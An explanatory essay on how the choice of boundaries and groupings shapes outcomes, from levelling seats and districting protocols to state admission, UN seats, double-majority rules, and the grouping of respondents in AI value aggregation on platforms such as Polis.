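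Denmark exceeded this limit in 2022. According to the University of Cambridge, its 40 levelling seats were too few to correct the regional results, and the Social Democrats won one more seat than their national vote justified. Nothing similar had happened since 1947. The extra seat gave the left bloc a majority even though the right bloc had more votes.

### Why no fixed number of seats is always enough

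Holdum and Klausen prove that no system with at least two regional units can guarantee all of the following:

- parties keep every seat they win regionally;
- parties' national totals match a proportional division of the vote;
- the number of seats in parliament stays the same.

The conflict can arise even if all units are equal and each region has exactly the number of regional seats that its votes justify. Suppose 100 units have 1,802 voters each and elect one member each. The Red party gets 202 votes in 99 of them and none in the last, where a local party gets 202. Eight other parties get 200 votes in every unit. Red wins 99 seats with 19,998 votes, while each of the eight other parties has 20,000 votes and no seats.

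Each of the eight has more votes than Red, so in a proportional parliament each should have at least 99 seats. Correcting the regional results would take at least 792 compensatory seats. Each additional such party would require another 99, so no fixed number of them can be enough for every possible election.

Real votes are never arranged so neatly, and a system without a guarantee can still produce proportional results for decades, as Denmark's did. But the example helps to explain why such systems have come under strain as more parties win substantial support. Leaving aside minimum vote thresholds and other special rules, Holdum and Klausen classify national systems by what they give up:

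| What the system gives up | Examples |
|---|---|
| A fixed number of seats | Germany in 2021 |
| Parties always keeping their regional seats | Sweden, Germany since its 2023 reform, Denmark from 1948 to 1953 |
| Guaranteed proportionality | Denmark today, Iceland, Norway, Austria, South Africa |

In the first two rows, regrouping voters cannot change the parties' shares of the seats. To achieve this, Germany's parliament had to grow from its standard 598 members to 736 in 2021. Under the reformed system, a candidate can win a local contest and still not get a seat. Countries in the last row avoid both problems, but a mapmaker could in principle exploit any regional result that the compensatory seats cannot correct.

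### Setting the party totals first

Holdum and Klausen propose a method that guarantees proportionality in a parliament of fixed size. Officials first use the national vote to determine how many seats each party gets. They then divide each party's votes in each region by 1, 3, 5 and so on, and rank all the quotients together. Working down the list, they award a seat for each quotient unless the party or the region already has all its seats.

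Their trial on the 1981 Senate election in the Belgian province of Brabant shows the drawback of this. The Nivelles area had three seats, two of which went to its largest parties, PS and PRL. The third-placed party, PSC, had 24,590 votes there but was entitled to only one seat in the province, which it had already received in Brussels, where its quotient was higher. The last seat in Nivelles went to FDF-RW, which had 17,879 votes there and was still entitled to a seat after all the seats in Brussels and Leuven had been filled.

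In another election, even a region's largest party could fail to win a seat there. Holdum and Klausen show that no method can guarantee a seat for every region's largest party, proportionality, and a fixed number of members all at once. *Biproportional* systems, which several Swiss cantons use to fix the totals for both parties and regions, have the same limitation. Under either method, redrawing the regions cannot give a party more seats, but it can still change which of the party's candidates are elected.

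## Who draws the boundaries, and procedures that constrain them

In most American states, the people who draw the congressional map have a stake in the result. According to *Redistricting Reforms Reduce Gerrymandering by Constraining Partisan Actors* (McCartan, Kenny and colleagues, 2026), legislatures drew the first version of the map after the 2020 census in 29 of the 44 states with more than one district. The other 15 used commissions. A state can take the choice of map away from an interested party without giving up winner-take-all districts. It can choose the map by formula, make the parties check each other, or appoint a commission.

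### Letting a formula choose

Suppose the law accepted only maps that bring each party's share of the seats as close as possible to its share of the votes. A biased mapmaker could then do little harm. Puppe and Tasnádi studied formulas of this kind for two parties whose supporters are known. They set five conditions:

- In a state with two districts, the formula must settle whether the result is 2–0 or 1–1.
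- It must settle this the same way in all two-district states where the same results are possible.
- If it accepts a map, it must accept every other map that gives the parties the same numbers of seats.
- If it accepts a map, it must also accept any group of that map's districts as a map of the area they cover (*consistency*).
- Its choices must stay the same if the parties exchange supporters (*anonymity*).

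The nine voters from the first section show how these conditions conflict. Five of them support a, and the proportional formula accepts aab / aab / abb because two seats out of three is closer to 56% than one seat is. But the first two units contain four a voters and two b voters. For that area alone, the formula selects aaa / abb, because one seat out of two is closer to 67% than both seats are, so it accepts the whole map but rejects part of it. A formula that makes the parties' seats as equal as possible fails on the same example. Every map of the nine voters gives one party two seats and the other party one, so this formula accepts every map, but it also selects aaa / abb for the smaller area.

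Puppe and Tasnádi prove that the only formulas that meet the first four conditions are those that give a particular party as many seats as possible. Such a formula produces that party's gerrymander and violates anonymity. The proof assumes that any lawful map can be turned into any other by redrawing two districts at a time.

The theorem is less discouraging than it sounds, because some of its conditions are easy to give up. The second condition may require the same result for a party with 55% of the votes and a party with 70%, since either could win one or both of two districts. Puppe and Tasnádi defend consistency by arguing that unfairness in one area should not make up for unfairness in another. But someone who wants the statewide total to be proportional may accept local imbalances that cancel out. In practice, a huge number of maps usually satisfy a formula based on seat counts, so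 someone still has to choose among them.

### I cut, you freeze

*A partisan districting protocol with provably nonpartisan outcomes* (Pegden, Procaccia and Yu, 2017) adapts to districting the method of sharing a cake in which one person cuts and the other chooses. The first party draws a complete map. The second party freezes one district, which can no longer be changed, and redraws the rest. The first party then freezes one of the new districts and redraws the remainder, and the parties continue to alternate until every district is frozen. Each party draws about half of the final districts, but its opponent chooses which of its districts to keep.

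Suppose a small party has 120 voters, a large one has 180, and one party alone gets to divide all the voters into three units of 100. The small party could put 60 of its voters in each of two units and win both. The large party could put 60 of its voters in every unit and win all three.

If the small party moves first under the protocol, the best play goes like this:

1. The small party draws units with 60, 60 and 0 of its own voters.
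2. The large party freezes the unit with none. The other two units now contain 120 small-party voters and 80 large-party voters. The large party redraws them so that all 80 of its voters are in the same unit.
3. The small party freezes one of these units, which leaves only the other. The large party has won two units and the small party one.

If the large party moves first, it puts 60 of its voters in every unit. The small party freezes one unit, then gathers its remaining 80 voters in another and wins it. The large party again wins 2–1.

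Pegden and colleagues prove that, ties aside, the party that moves first wins a majority of the units exactly when it has a majority of the voters. As the number of units grows, the share of units won by a party with a share α ≤ 1/2 of the voters approaches 2α². With 40% of the voters, it wins 32% of the units, whoever moves first. It could win 80% by drawing the map alone, and an efficiency gap of zero would give it 30%.

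The protocol also limits packing. In a state with n districts, either party can ensure that no district contains more than 2/√n of a given community whose population equals that of one district. With 36 districts, the limit is a third of the community. This guarantee holds even if districts must be connected. However, a party could use the same power to split up a minority community that wants a district of its own.

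In a simpler version, each party freezes a district it has just drawn. This gives more proportional results, since a party with more than 40% of the voters can always win at least four of ten districts. Pegden and colleagues still prefer the other version, because the simpler one would let each party protect its incumbents and pack whomever it liked in its half of the map.

The guarantees about seats assume that a party can put any voter in any unit and that 50.1% is a safe majority. If one party leads in every neighbourhood, it wins every district under any protocol. Pegden and colleagues expect that moving first or second will still make little difference on real maps, but they have not proved it.

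### Define and combine

A state with 20 districts would need 20 rounds of freezing. Palmer, Schneer and DeLuca (2023), in *A Partisan Solution to Partisan Gerrymandering*, propose a protocol with only two moves. For N districts, one party (the definer) draws 2N connected half-districts with equal populations. The other (the combiner) joins neighbouring half-districts in pairs.

In the 300-voter example there are six half-units of 50 voters. If the small party is the definer, it can fill two of them with its own voters and put five in each of the other four. The large party's best reply is to pair the two full ones, because any other pairing would let the small party win two units by 55 to 45. The small party then wins one unit. If the large party is the definer, it can put 30 of its voters in each half-unit. Every possible pair then has 60 large-party voters, so the large party wins all three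 units.

This table shows how many of the three units the small party wins:

| Party that moves first | It draws alone | I cut, you freeze | Define–combine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Large | 0 | 1 | 0 |

In their analysis without geography, Palmer and colleagues also find the clearest improvement when a minority party controls the map. Geography constrains the definer further, because half-districts cover smaller areas than whole ones and so leave less room to combine distant groups of voters. Packing can also backfire. In BU Today's *Can Algorithms Lick Politicians’ Gerrymandering?*, Palmer explains that if Republicans drew half-districts that were 80% Democratic, Democrats could join each one to a half-district with a smaller Republican majority and win the combined district.

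Palmer and colleagues work through a simplified Iowa with 30 equal precincts, five districts and an evenly divided electorate. Either party could win four of the five seats if it chose among the 27,250 possible maps. Under define–combine, the definer has 7,713 ways to draw the half-districts and wins three seats.

They then had a computer search for each party's best moves in every state with at least two districts, using the 2020 presidential vote. Of the 429 seats, Democrats won 334 when they drew every map alone and 137 when Republicans did, a swing of 197. Under define–combine, Democrats won 249 as definers and 211 as combiners, a net difference of 38. Combining is the better role in some states, so adding up the differences state by state, regardless of which role gained, gives a swing of 46 seats. By that measure, the protocol removed more than three quarters of the advantage from controlling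 the map.

These searches may miss a strong first move, especially because the computer must also look for the best reply to every set of half-districts it tries. Missing one would make the protocol look fairer than it is. On small grids, where the computer could check every map, define–combine still greatly reduced the advantage.

Districts where a minority group is the majority need separate treatment. In ten trials for Georgia, Palmer and colleagues drew four majority-Black districts first and applied the protocol to the other ten. The order of moves made no difference in seven trials and changed one seat in the other three. When one party drew the ten districts alone, the difference was three to six seats. Palmer and colleagues assumed that federal courts would continue to enforce the Voting Rights Act, but the Supreme Court has since weakened the Act's protection for majority-minority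 districts.

Define–combine did better than the maps adopted after 2020 that legislatures and commissions of politicians had drawn, and about as well as those drawn by independent commissions and court-appointed experts. A state that already has a good commission would therefore probably gain little from define–combine.

### Whether commissions reduce bias

Earlier studies of commissions reached conflicting conclusions, partly because the states that adopt them differ from those that don't. McCartan and colleagues therefore compared each state's maps from after the 2010 and 2020 censuses. They measured how far each map departed from neutral, computer-drawn maps of the same state, and tested whether the departure shrank more where the procedure had changed. They also scored each procedure from 0 to about 4, based on how far one party could skew the map if it held every partisan office. Michigan's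 score fell from nearly 4 to 0 when an independent commission took over map drawing from the legislature.

They estimate that a reform of that size moves a map about 0.6 seats closer to the neutral average, with a plausible range from 0.06 to 1.20. This is a large effect, since gerrymandering usually gains a party less than one or two seats in a state. The share of competitive seats rises from 25% to about 43%. But only eight states' scores changed, some because of court rulings rather than new commissions, and there was too little earlier data to check whether these states had been following the same trend as the others. The evidence that strong reforms reduce bias is therefore better than the evidence for how much they reduce it.

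How a commission is designed matters a great deal. Michigan chooses its commissioners partly by lottery, and no party can veto their map. New York's commission could not agree on a map in the last cycle, so the legislature drew one, which a court struck down as a gerrymander. Virginia's commission, with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, also failed to agree. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, Wang and Sippy found less bias where commissions had the final say and courts could review their maps. They also report that legislatures often undermined the work of commissions that were only advisory or were dominated by one party.

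McCartan and colleagues project that Michigan's system would give Democrats 7.8 more seats if every state adopted it. They warn that this is an extrapolation and that commissions need not always favour Democrats. The projection depends on where voters live and which party controls which states. In *Will Partisan Redistricting Tip Congress*, Grossmann says Eric McGhee has found that both parties gerrymander more and more aggressively when they have control.

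### Commissions in the 2025–26 redrawing

California's commission was independent of the legislature, but voters could still override its map. In November 2025, after Texas had redrawn its map, 64.4% of California voters approved Proposition 50, which replaced the commission's congressional map for three election cycles (Brookings, *Will Virginia be the final mid-decade redistricting battle?*, 2026).

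Virginia's voters narrowly approved a new map in April 2026. It could have turned the Democrats' 6–5 majority in the state's congressional delegation into 10–1, according to WMEQ's *Virginia Supreme Court Issues Ruling On New Congressional Map* (2026), but the state's highest court struck it down in May. Democrats still gained two seats in November, as Millard (2026) had suggested they might in *Democrats could win Virginia House seats without redistricting*. Political Wire's *Virginia Democrats Won’t Rule Out New Maps* (2026) reports that leading lawmakers may try again. Ohio did not have to bypass its commission, because the members agreed on a map that could add two Republican seats.

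Some legislatures declined to pass new maps that would have helped the majority party, even though no commission stopped them. More than 20 Republicans in Indiana's legislature joined Democrats to reject a map that could have gained Republicans two seats, and Maryland's Democratic Senate president blocked a vote on a map meant to win the state's only Republican seat for Democrats.

California's vote exposed a weakness of state redistricting commissions. Each commission binds only one state, but control of the House depends on all of them, so a party that gives up partisan maps where it governs can lose seats nationally if its rival does not do the same. Better commissioners could not have fixed this. A federal rule could bind both parties at once, but passing it would require votes from members elected under the existing maps.

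### Who chooses the procedure

Someone must also decide which party moves first, how compact districts must be, and who may serve on a commission. The wording of a ballot question can matter too. According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *State Legislative Update Independent Citizen Redistricting Commissions*, one proposed commission lost partly because voters read on the ballot that the commission would be required to gerrymander, the opposite of what the amendment provided.

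These procedures reduce the mapmaker's power rather than just handing it to someone else. A party can gain from choosing the procedure and who moves first, but less than from controlling the map. In the 300-voter example, the large party would win one more seat by moving first under define–combine than it would under the other protocol, whereas control of the whole map is worth two. In the national simulations, the order of moves was worth 46 seats and control of the maps was worth 197. People who settle the procedure years ahead also know less about how votes will fall.

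Getting a legislature to accept such a procedure is harder. Palmer and colleagues think commissions are unlikely to spread to states where citizens cannot propose laws, because legislators would have to give up their power. Palmer and colleagues hope legislators will accept define–combine more readily, since both parties keep a role.

A procedure also has to stay in force to constrain the people who draw the maps. In 2024, Utah's supreme court stopped the legislature from repealing a redistricting reform that voters had approved in 2018, and held that lawmakers need a compelling reason to change such reforms. In California, the voters themselves set aside the commission's map. In *California's congressional gerrymander worked. What happens after the next census?*, Walters (2026) expects the state's Democrats to seek favourable maps again when the next census requires new districts.

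## States and nations as units: splitting, merging and admission

A redistricting commission draws the boundaries of a fixed number of districts. In the United States Senate and the United Nations General Assembly, every member state has the same number of votes whatever its population, so a side can also gain by changing the number of states.

### Dividing one unit into three

Suppose a federation has five units of 20 voters, and each unit casts one vote. Side A wins three units and side B wins two, all by 12 votes to 8, so A leads the pooled total by 52 to 48. The voters keep the same opinions throughout this table:

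| | Units for A | Units for B |
|---|---|---|
| Original borders | 3 | 2 |
| One of B's units divided in two | 3 | 3 |
| One of B's units divided in three | 3 | 4 |
| Two of A's units merged instead | 2 | 2 |

The three new units might vote 4–3, 4–3 and 4–2 for B, and B would then have a majority of the units but only 48% of the votes. More generally, if A has m units and B has n, B needs to divide one of its units into m − n + 1 pieces for a tie and m − n + 2 for a majority.

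B must lead by at least one vote in every piece, and these leads add up to the original lead of four votes, so B can get at most four units out of this one, each won by 3–2. Splitting is the reverse of packing because it uses surplus votes that had won nothing to win extra units.

A can reply by dividing a unit of its own. Free and slave states competed in a similar way for control of the U.S. Senate before the Civil War. *Congress and the Territorial Expansion of the United States* (McCarty, Poole and Rosenthal 1999) describes how Congress contained this competition for a time by admitting states in pairs, such as Arkansas with Michigan and Florida with Iowa. The arrangement ended in 1850, when California entered as a free state without a matching slave state.

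### Two Dakotas instead of one

After the Civil War, the contest over admission was between parties. According to *Stacking the Senate, Changing the Nation* (Stewart and Weingast, 1992), Republican leaders feared that the return of the Southern states would restore the Democrats' old dominance. Republicans could hold the Senate by admitting new western states, and the Dakota Territory was large and reliably Republican.

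There were reasons besides party advantage to divide Dakota Territory. Snopes' *Was Dakota Territory Split Into 2 States To Get More Republican Senators?* quotes the historian Elwyn Robinson, who found that local leaders in the territory's south had planned a division from the beginning. The railroads ran east and west, so the northern and southern halves had little contact. But these leaders were all Republicans, and their party's 1888 national platform called for two states, while Dakota's Democrats had wanted one.

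Republicans won the presidency and both houses of Congress that November. Before the new Congress met, the Democrats who still controlled the House agreed to admit the two Dakotas and Washington in exchange for Montana, which they expected to win. In one of the last House votes on the package, all 128 Republicans voted in favour and Democrats voted 99 to 17 against. Section 2 of the law divides Dakota along the seventh standard parallel, a surveyors' line (Washington State Legislature, *Enabling Act*).

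The historian Heather Cox Richardson (2026) reports in *February 21, 2026* that a newspaper close to the administration expected eight new Republican senators and a Senate of 47 Republicans to 37 Democrats. Both expectations were met, but only after rival legislatures in Montana each sent two senators to Washington and the Senate's Republican majority seated the Republican pair. If Dakota had been admitted as one state, the Senate would have been 45 to 37. Splitting Dakota therefore added two of the eight seats, and admitting the territories added the other six.

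Stewart and Weingast estimate how Congress would have looked if territories had become states only on reaching the customary population. Their estimate doesn't measure the effect of dividing Dakota, because it keeps the two states separate. North Dakota also wasn't unusually small for its time, with about 176,000 people when it entered, more than Montana, Idaho or Wyoming. Nevada, which Republicans had admitted in 1864 with about 21,000 people, is a much clearer case of a party ignoring the usual standard.

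The party also gained less from the new senators than one would expect from their number. McCarty and colleagues find that western Republicans generally supported high tariffs, as the party wanted, but often voted against its hard-money policy. Both parties misjudged other territories too. Democrats supported statehood for Utah for years, and Utah then sent two Republicans to the Senate. A party can't correct such a mistake by redrawing the state, as a mapmaker can redraw a district after the next census.

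Congress also tried merging territories. In 1904 the House voted to admit Arizona and New Mexico, which Democrats favoured, as one state, and Oklahoma, which Republicans favoured, as another. Arizona and New Mexico would have shared two senators instead of having four. Arizona's voters rejected the merger by a large margin, and the two territories became separate states in 1912.

### Three seats for the Soviet Union

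When the Allies planned the United Nations, they had to decide what counted as a nation. According to Roosevelt, as Time reported in *The Tangled Web*, Stalin first wanted 16 votes in the General Assembly, and Roosevelt replied that the United States might then ask for 48, one for each state.

According to the American minutes published by the U.S. State Department, the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, reduced the Soviet request at Yalta on 7 February 1945 to seats for three Soviet republics, Ukraine, Byelorussia (now Belarus) and Lithuania, or at least two of them. He argued that they had suffered most in the war, and pointed out that Canada, Australia and the other British Dominions would have their own seats. Roosevelt worried about the principle of one vote for each member. Churchill was more sympathetic, since Britain could hardly defend the Dominions' seats while treating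 the Soviet request as absurd.

Molotov overstated the similarity between the Soviet republics and the British Dominions. Churchill told the meeting that Britain had had no means of forcing the Dominions into the war. Moscow, however, decided how its republics would vote, so a seat for Ukraine gave the Soviet government another vote in the Assembly instead of adding another government, as a seat for Canada did.

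Roosevelt agreed to support two of the republics, then feared that the Senate would object to the United States having only one vote. Churchill, in *Prime Minister Churchill to President Roosevelt*, left it to the United States to propose how to express its equality with other members. After the bargain leaked to the press, the United States announced that it would not ask for more votes. The founding conference admitted both republics in April.

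The Soviet Union thus had three of the 51 original votes, or 5.9%, instead of one of 49, or 2.0%. This was a small gain in a body whose resolutions are mostly not binding, and far less valuable than the Soviet veto in the Security Council. When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, Russia took over its seat, Ukraine and Belarus kept the seats it had requested for them, and the other republics soon had one each, making fifteen in all. In March 2022, Ukraine voted for the Assembly's resolution demanding that Russia withdraw its invading forces, and Belarus voted against it.

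### Pack the Union

*Pack the Union*, an anonymous note in the Harvard Law Review, proposes an extreme form of splitting. As quoted in Dakota Free Press' *Harvard Law Note Proposes 127 New States to Fix Unequal Representation* (2020), it would have Congress shrink the District of Columbia to a few federal buildings and admit the city's 127 neighbourhoods as states. The new states would then help pass four constitutional amendments, which would transfer the Senate's power to a body that represents citizens equally, enlarge the House so that all districts are equal in size, elect the president by popular vote, and require future amendments to have the support of states representing most Americans.

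Admitting a state takes only a simple majority in Congress, whereas a constitutional amendment needs two thirds of both houses and three quarters of the states. With 177 states, three quarters would be 133, so the 127 new states would need only six existing states to ratify with them. The new states would also have 254 of the 354 senators, which is more than two thirds. A two-thirds majority would be harder to reach in the House, because each new state would probably have just one representative, and supporters would still need the votes of more than half of the other members.

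The new states would have about 5,400 people each on average. Washingtonian's *Harvard Law Review Article Advocates Turning DC's Neighborhoods Into 127 States* (2020) approvingly cites the note's comparison with Nevada, which supposedly entered the Union with less than a quarter of the population of the Columbia Heights neighbourhood. This can only be right if it uses Nevada's 1860 census count of 6,857. Using the estimate for 1864, Columbia Heights would need more than about 84,000 people, or one in eight residents of the whole city.

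The proposal would use the equal votes of states with unequal populations to abolish those equal votes. It depends on the new states voting to give up the enormous Senate majority they had just gained. If they refused, the Senate would be more unequal than before. Another party could also copy the method, since any majority in Congress with a friendly state legislature could divide that state into several.

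A more conventional dispute concerns statehood for Puerto Rico and the whole District of Columbia. The Free Press' *Packing the Court Would Shred the Constitution* quotes the Democratic strategist James Carville, who wants his party to admit both on its first day in full control of the government. Republicans object that this would shift the Senate towards Democrats, while supporters point out that the District has more residents than two existing states. Both points can be true. Mistaken forecasts over the past century are a reason for caution about how Puerto Rico would vote.

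### Why borders are harder to redraw

A legislature can redraw its districts with an ordinary bill, and American states do so at least once a decade. By contrast, only 37 states have joined the Union since the original 13 formed it, the last in 1959, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Admission of States to the Union* (2024). Under the Constitution, dividing or combining existing states requires the consent of their legislatures as well as of Congress, according to the U.S. Senate's *Constitution Day 2018* (2018). Dakota was still a territory when it was divided, so Congress alone could make that decision.

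This consent is hard to get even when a division would help the state's own side. In 1845 Congress agreed that Texas could later become as many as five states. Four years later, Daniel Webster considered dividing it into three to compensate the South for a free California. Texans opposed the idea, partly because they feared for their trade. Many also doubted that new states in the southwest, where there were few slaves, would keep slavery, so dividing Texas might have created free states on their own border.

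The main exception came during the Civil War, when Congress made the unionist counties of western Virginia a separate state in 1863, although the secessionist government that controlled most of Virginia had not agreed. A new country needs a recommendation from the Security Council to join the United Nations, and any of the council's five permanent members can veto it.

### Why old borders still favour someone

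A party can't move fixed borders before the next election, but they still affect who wins. They can favor one party even though most were determined by factors unrelated to present-day voting, such as rivers, wars, land surveys or, in Dakota, the direction of the railroads.

Borders determine which minorities form a majority in at least one unit. Suppose a federation has five units of 20 people, each unit has one vote, and 16 of the 100 people belong to a minority. If 12 of them live in the same unit, they control one of the five votes. If a border instead runs through their region and leaves eight in each of two units, they control none.

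In the 1870s, Hispanic residents were a small minority in the United States but a majority in New Mexico. McCarty and colleagues think Congress more likely refused to admit New Mexico in 1875 for this reason than because it doubted the territory's loyalty to the Republicans. The unionists of western Virginia were a minority until they had their own state. There are more Kurds than there are people in most UN member states, but they live mainly in Turkey, Iran, Iraq and Syria, are a minority in each, and have no UN seat.

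Requiring units to have equal populations would not be enough to make borders fair, because a mapmaker could still divide the Kurds among several units or unite them in one. Someone has to judge which communities should decide things separately, and people who disagree about that will disagree about whether a border is fair.

### Double majorities

A *double majority* rule sets two tests for a proposal: enough units must support it, and so must enough people. Suppose the federation from the first example requires more than half of both, and each unit's vote counts for all 20 of its people. After B divides one of its units into three, the results change as follows:

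| | A's proposals | B's proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Original borders | Pass, with 3 of 5 units and 60% of the people | Fail, with 2 of 5 units and 40% |
| One B unit divided in three | Fail, with 3 of 7 units and 60% | Fail, with 4 of 7 units and 40% |

B still can't pass anything, because dividing a unit adds no people. But it can now block everything A proposes, which is enough for a side that wants to keep the current laws. Congress has a similar pair of tests, since a bill must pass both the House and the Senate. The power to block bills was also enough for Republicans, who, according to McCarty and colleagues, wanted the western senators mainly to protect laws they had already passed in case Democrats won the House and the presidency.

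The Council of the European Union, where national governments vote on laws, uses higher thresholds. A proposal from the European Commission usually needs at least 55% of the member states, which is currently 15 of 27, and these must contain at least 65% of the Union's population. There is one exception: if fewer than four states withhold their support, the proposal passes even without the 65%. The table assumes that a divided state's successors all remain members and vote as it did:

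| Support before the split | Which state divides | Support afterwards | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 of 27 states, 60% of people: fails | A supporter, into any number | Still 60% of people | Still fails |
| 15 of 27 states, 66% of people: passes | An opponent, into two | 15 of 28 states, where 16 are needed | Now fails |
| 14 of 27 states, 70% of people: fails | A supporter, into three | 16 of 29 states, where 16 are needed | Now passes |
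| 24 of 27 states, 53% of people: passes | An opponent, into two | 24 of 28 states, with four opposed | Now fails |

The population test stops a coalition with too few people from passing a law by splitting its states into more states. Splitting can still help opponents block a law, or help a coalition with enough people but too few states pass one. The last row roughly matches Germany, France and Italy, which have about 47% of the Union's people but cannot block a proposal by themselves because they are only three states. If any one of them became two member states, the same people could block it.

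The population test also ignores the margin within each country, as winner-take-all districts ignore the margin within each district, because a government's vote counts for everyone in its country. If a border gave a dissenting minority its own government, those people would be counted on the other side.

In practice, the European Union's admission rules are a stronger barrier to splitting than its voting rule is. Every existing member must agree to admit a new one, and the Commission has said that a region that secedes from a member state would have to apply for membership from outside.

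Switzerland deals with splitting more directly. An amendment to its constitution needs a majority of the people voting and a majority of the cantons, its member states. When Basel divided in two in 1833, each half received half a cantonal vote, so the division created no extra voting power. Jura, however, received a full vote when it separated from Bern in 1979, after a majority of the people and of the cantons had approved the new canton.

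## Grouping respondents when AI is to follow many people's values

Some researchers want AI systems to act on the combined values of a whole society, not just those of the company that builds them. This requires turning many people's answers into one set of instructions. If the method first sorts respondents into groups, the instructions can depend on how it groups them, just as an election result can depend on how the districts are drawn.

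A developer who groups respondents has more freedom than someone drawing electoral districts, who has to rely on forecasts of how people will vote and keep neighbours together. The developer can look at everyone's answers before choosing the groups, and can put any two respondents together wherever they live.

### Why the designer has to choose

In *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Seth Baum argues that people cannot leave these choices to the AI. The article, first published online in 2017, responds to two proposals. In "bottom-up ethics", an AI learns right and wrong from the people it deals with, much as a child does. In "coherent extrapolated volition", which Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2004, a very powerful AI works out what people would want if they were as intelligent as it is, and acts on that. Both proposals appeal to designers who think it unfair to impose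 their own values on others, or who would rather not think about ethics at all.

Baum's argument has five steps:

1. Before an AI can follow society's values, someone must decide whose values count (*standing*), how to find out what they are (*measurement*) and how to combine them (*aggregation*).
2. Different decisions give different results, and more than one of them is defensible.
3. Some methods of aggregation cluster people into groups, and their results depend on the clusters. Baum's examples are gerrymandered districts and the modifiable areal unit problem.
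4. Society's combined values cannot settle these questions, because there are no combined values until someone has answered them.
5. The designer therefore has to answer them, and in doing so influences what the AI will do.

One of Baum's examples for the second step is an environmentalist who drives fast. A self-driving car that learned from her driving would go fast, while one that asked her how people ought to drive would save energy. One could argue that either method finds her real view.

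The fourth step rules out asking the public to choose the method, unless someone has already decided who may take part and how to count their answers. Democracies face the same difficulty when they decide who may vote. Baum points out that women first got the vote because men voted to give it to them.

Baum's *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* (2024) discusses designers who exploit this power, and gives gerrymandering as the standard way to do it at the aggregation stage. Because there are several respectable methods, a designer can work out which is likely to give the result they want and then defend it on principle. An outsider who looked only at the method would find nothing wrong with it.

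Baum and Slavkovik (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*. They argue that combining people's views only moves moral choices elsewhere, often to places where they are hard to see, rather than removing the need for them.

The argument shows that designers have a choice, but not how much depends on it. Seth Baum accepts that aggregation is irrelevant where people agree. Likewise, if every plausible grouping gave the same answer, the designer's choice of groups would be harmless. A designer can also give reasons for a grouping, as the drafters of a constitution do for theirs, so the circularity does not make every choice arbitrary. But those reasons have to come from outside the survey.

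### Counting everyone together

The obvious way to prevent gerrymandering is to give each person one vote and pool all the votes, because the total doesn't depend on how people are grouped.

Baum thinks pooling people's values with equal votes is sometimes an improvement. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from whoever talked to it on Twitter, and a few persistent users taught it obscenities that many other people did not want. Equal votes might have prevented that. But Baum warns that pooling can lead to a "tyranny of the majority", in which a large group overrides the rights and interests of a small one.

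Suppose 100 people vote on two possible rules for a chatbot, X and Y. They belong to three blocs whose members tend to think alike, and this many in each bloc agree with each rule:

| | Bloc A (40 people) | Bloc B (40 people) | Bloc C (20 people) | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule X | 36 | 24 | 4 | 64 |
| Rule Y | 24 | 24 | 12 | 60 |

Rule X wins the pooled count by 64 to 60, although four fifths of bloc C do not agree with it. 60% of every bloc supports rule Y. Someone who wants a rule that most people in every bloc can accept would prefer Y, but the pooled total doesn't show this advantage.

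Baum's warning is a good reason to look at more than the total, but a designer can't tell from it which minorities to look for. The United States Senate, Baum's example of protection, helps people in small states but does nothing for a minority scattered across large ones.

A designer can also protect minorities without grouping respondents. Yudkowsky suggested that a strong preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak one held by 60%. To apply this, the designer would have to compare how strongly different people feel. Baum notes that some people hold values they refuse to trade against anything. If two such people disagree, their preferences are infinitely strong in opposite directions, and the designer needs another rule to decide between them.

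### How Polis scores a statement

The best-known system that uses groups is Polis, a free online platform on which Taiwan's government consulted the public about regulating Uber. Participants write short statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on one another's. The software sorts them into opinion groups according to their votes, then scores each statement by its *group-informed consensus*. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Polis*, give the formula:

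score = the product, over all groups, of (agree votes in the group + 1) / (all votes in the group + 2).

Each fraction estimates the chance that a random member of the group agrees with the statement. The added 1 and 2 set this estimate at one half for a group that has not voted yet. The Computational Democracy Project, which runs Polis, says on its page *Group Informed Consensus* that the score is meant to counter the tyranny of the majority. Because the software multiplies the fractions, one small group united against a statement can keep the statement's score low, even if everyone else supports it. A group of 20 has the same influence on the product as a group of 40, just as large and small states have equal votes in the Senate.

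If the software treats the three blocs as three groups, the scores are:

- X: 37/42 × 25/42 × 5/22 = 0.12
- Y: 25/42 × 25/42 × 13/22 = 0.21

Rule Y wins. Now suppose the software puts blocs B and C in the same group of 60, where 28 people agree with X and 36 with Y:

- X: 37/42 × 29/62 = 0.41
- Y: 25/42 × 37/62 = 0.36

Rule X wins, although nobody has changed their vote. Bloc C's 20% support for X is no longer a separate factor, because it is now counted within the larger group's 47%. This resembles cracking, since bloc C loses the only group in which it had a majority.

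### Protecting the worst-off group

Remesh, another platform for consulting large numbers of people, scores a statement by its lowest approval rate in any group. This is a *max–min* rule, because it chooses the option whose minimum is highest. Developers can apply the same idea when training an AI model. They estimate how well the model's answers satisfy each group, then adjust the model to improve the result for the least satisfied group.

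The rule protects the worst-off group, but only among the groups that somebody has defined. This table shows both kinds of score for five ways of grouping the same 100 people:

| Groups | Product for X | Product for Y | Lowest rate for X | Lowest rate for Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C separate | 0.12 | 0.21 | 20% | 60% |
| A alone, B with C | 0.41 | 0.36 | 47% | 60% |
| B alone, A with C | 0.39 | 0.36 | 60% | 60% |
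| C alone, A with B | 0.17 | 0.35 | 20% | 60% |
| Two groups, each with half of every bloc | 0.40 | 0.36 | 64% | 60% |

The product favours Y only when bloc C has a group to itself. In this example, max–min also chooses Y when B and C share a group, and it gives a tie when A and C do. But it chooses X when each of two groups contains half of every bloc. Each group then has the same mix of blocs as the whole population, so its approval rates match the pooled ones and don't show bloc C's objection separately.

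Polis would probably not form such groups, because it groups people who vote alike. But a designer could easily form them by accident if they grouped people by age or region and the dispute had nothing to do with either. The designer could then truthfully say that the system serves its worst-off group.

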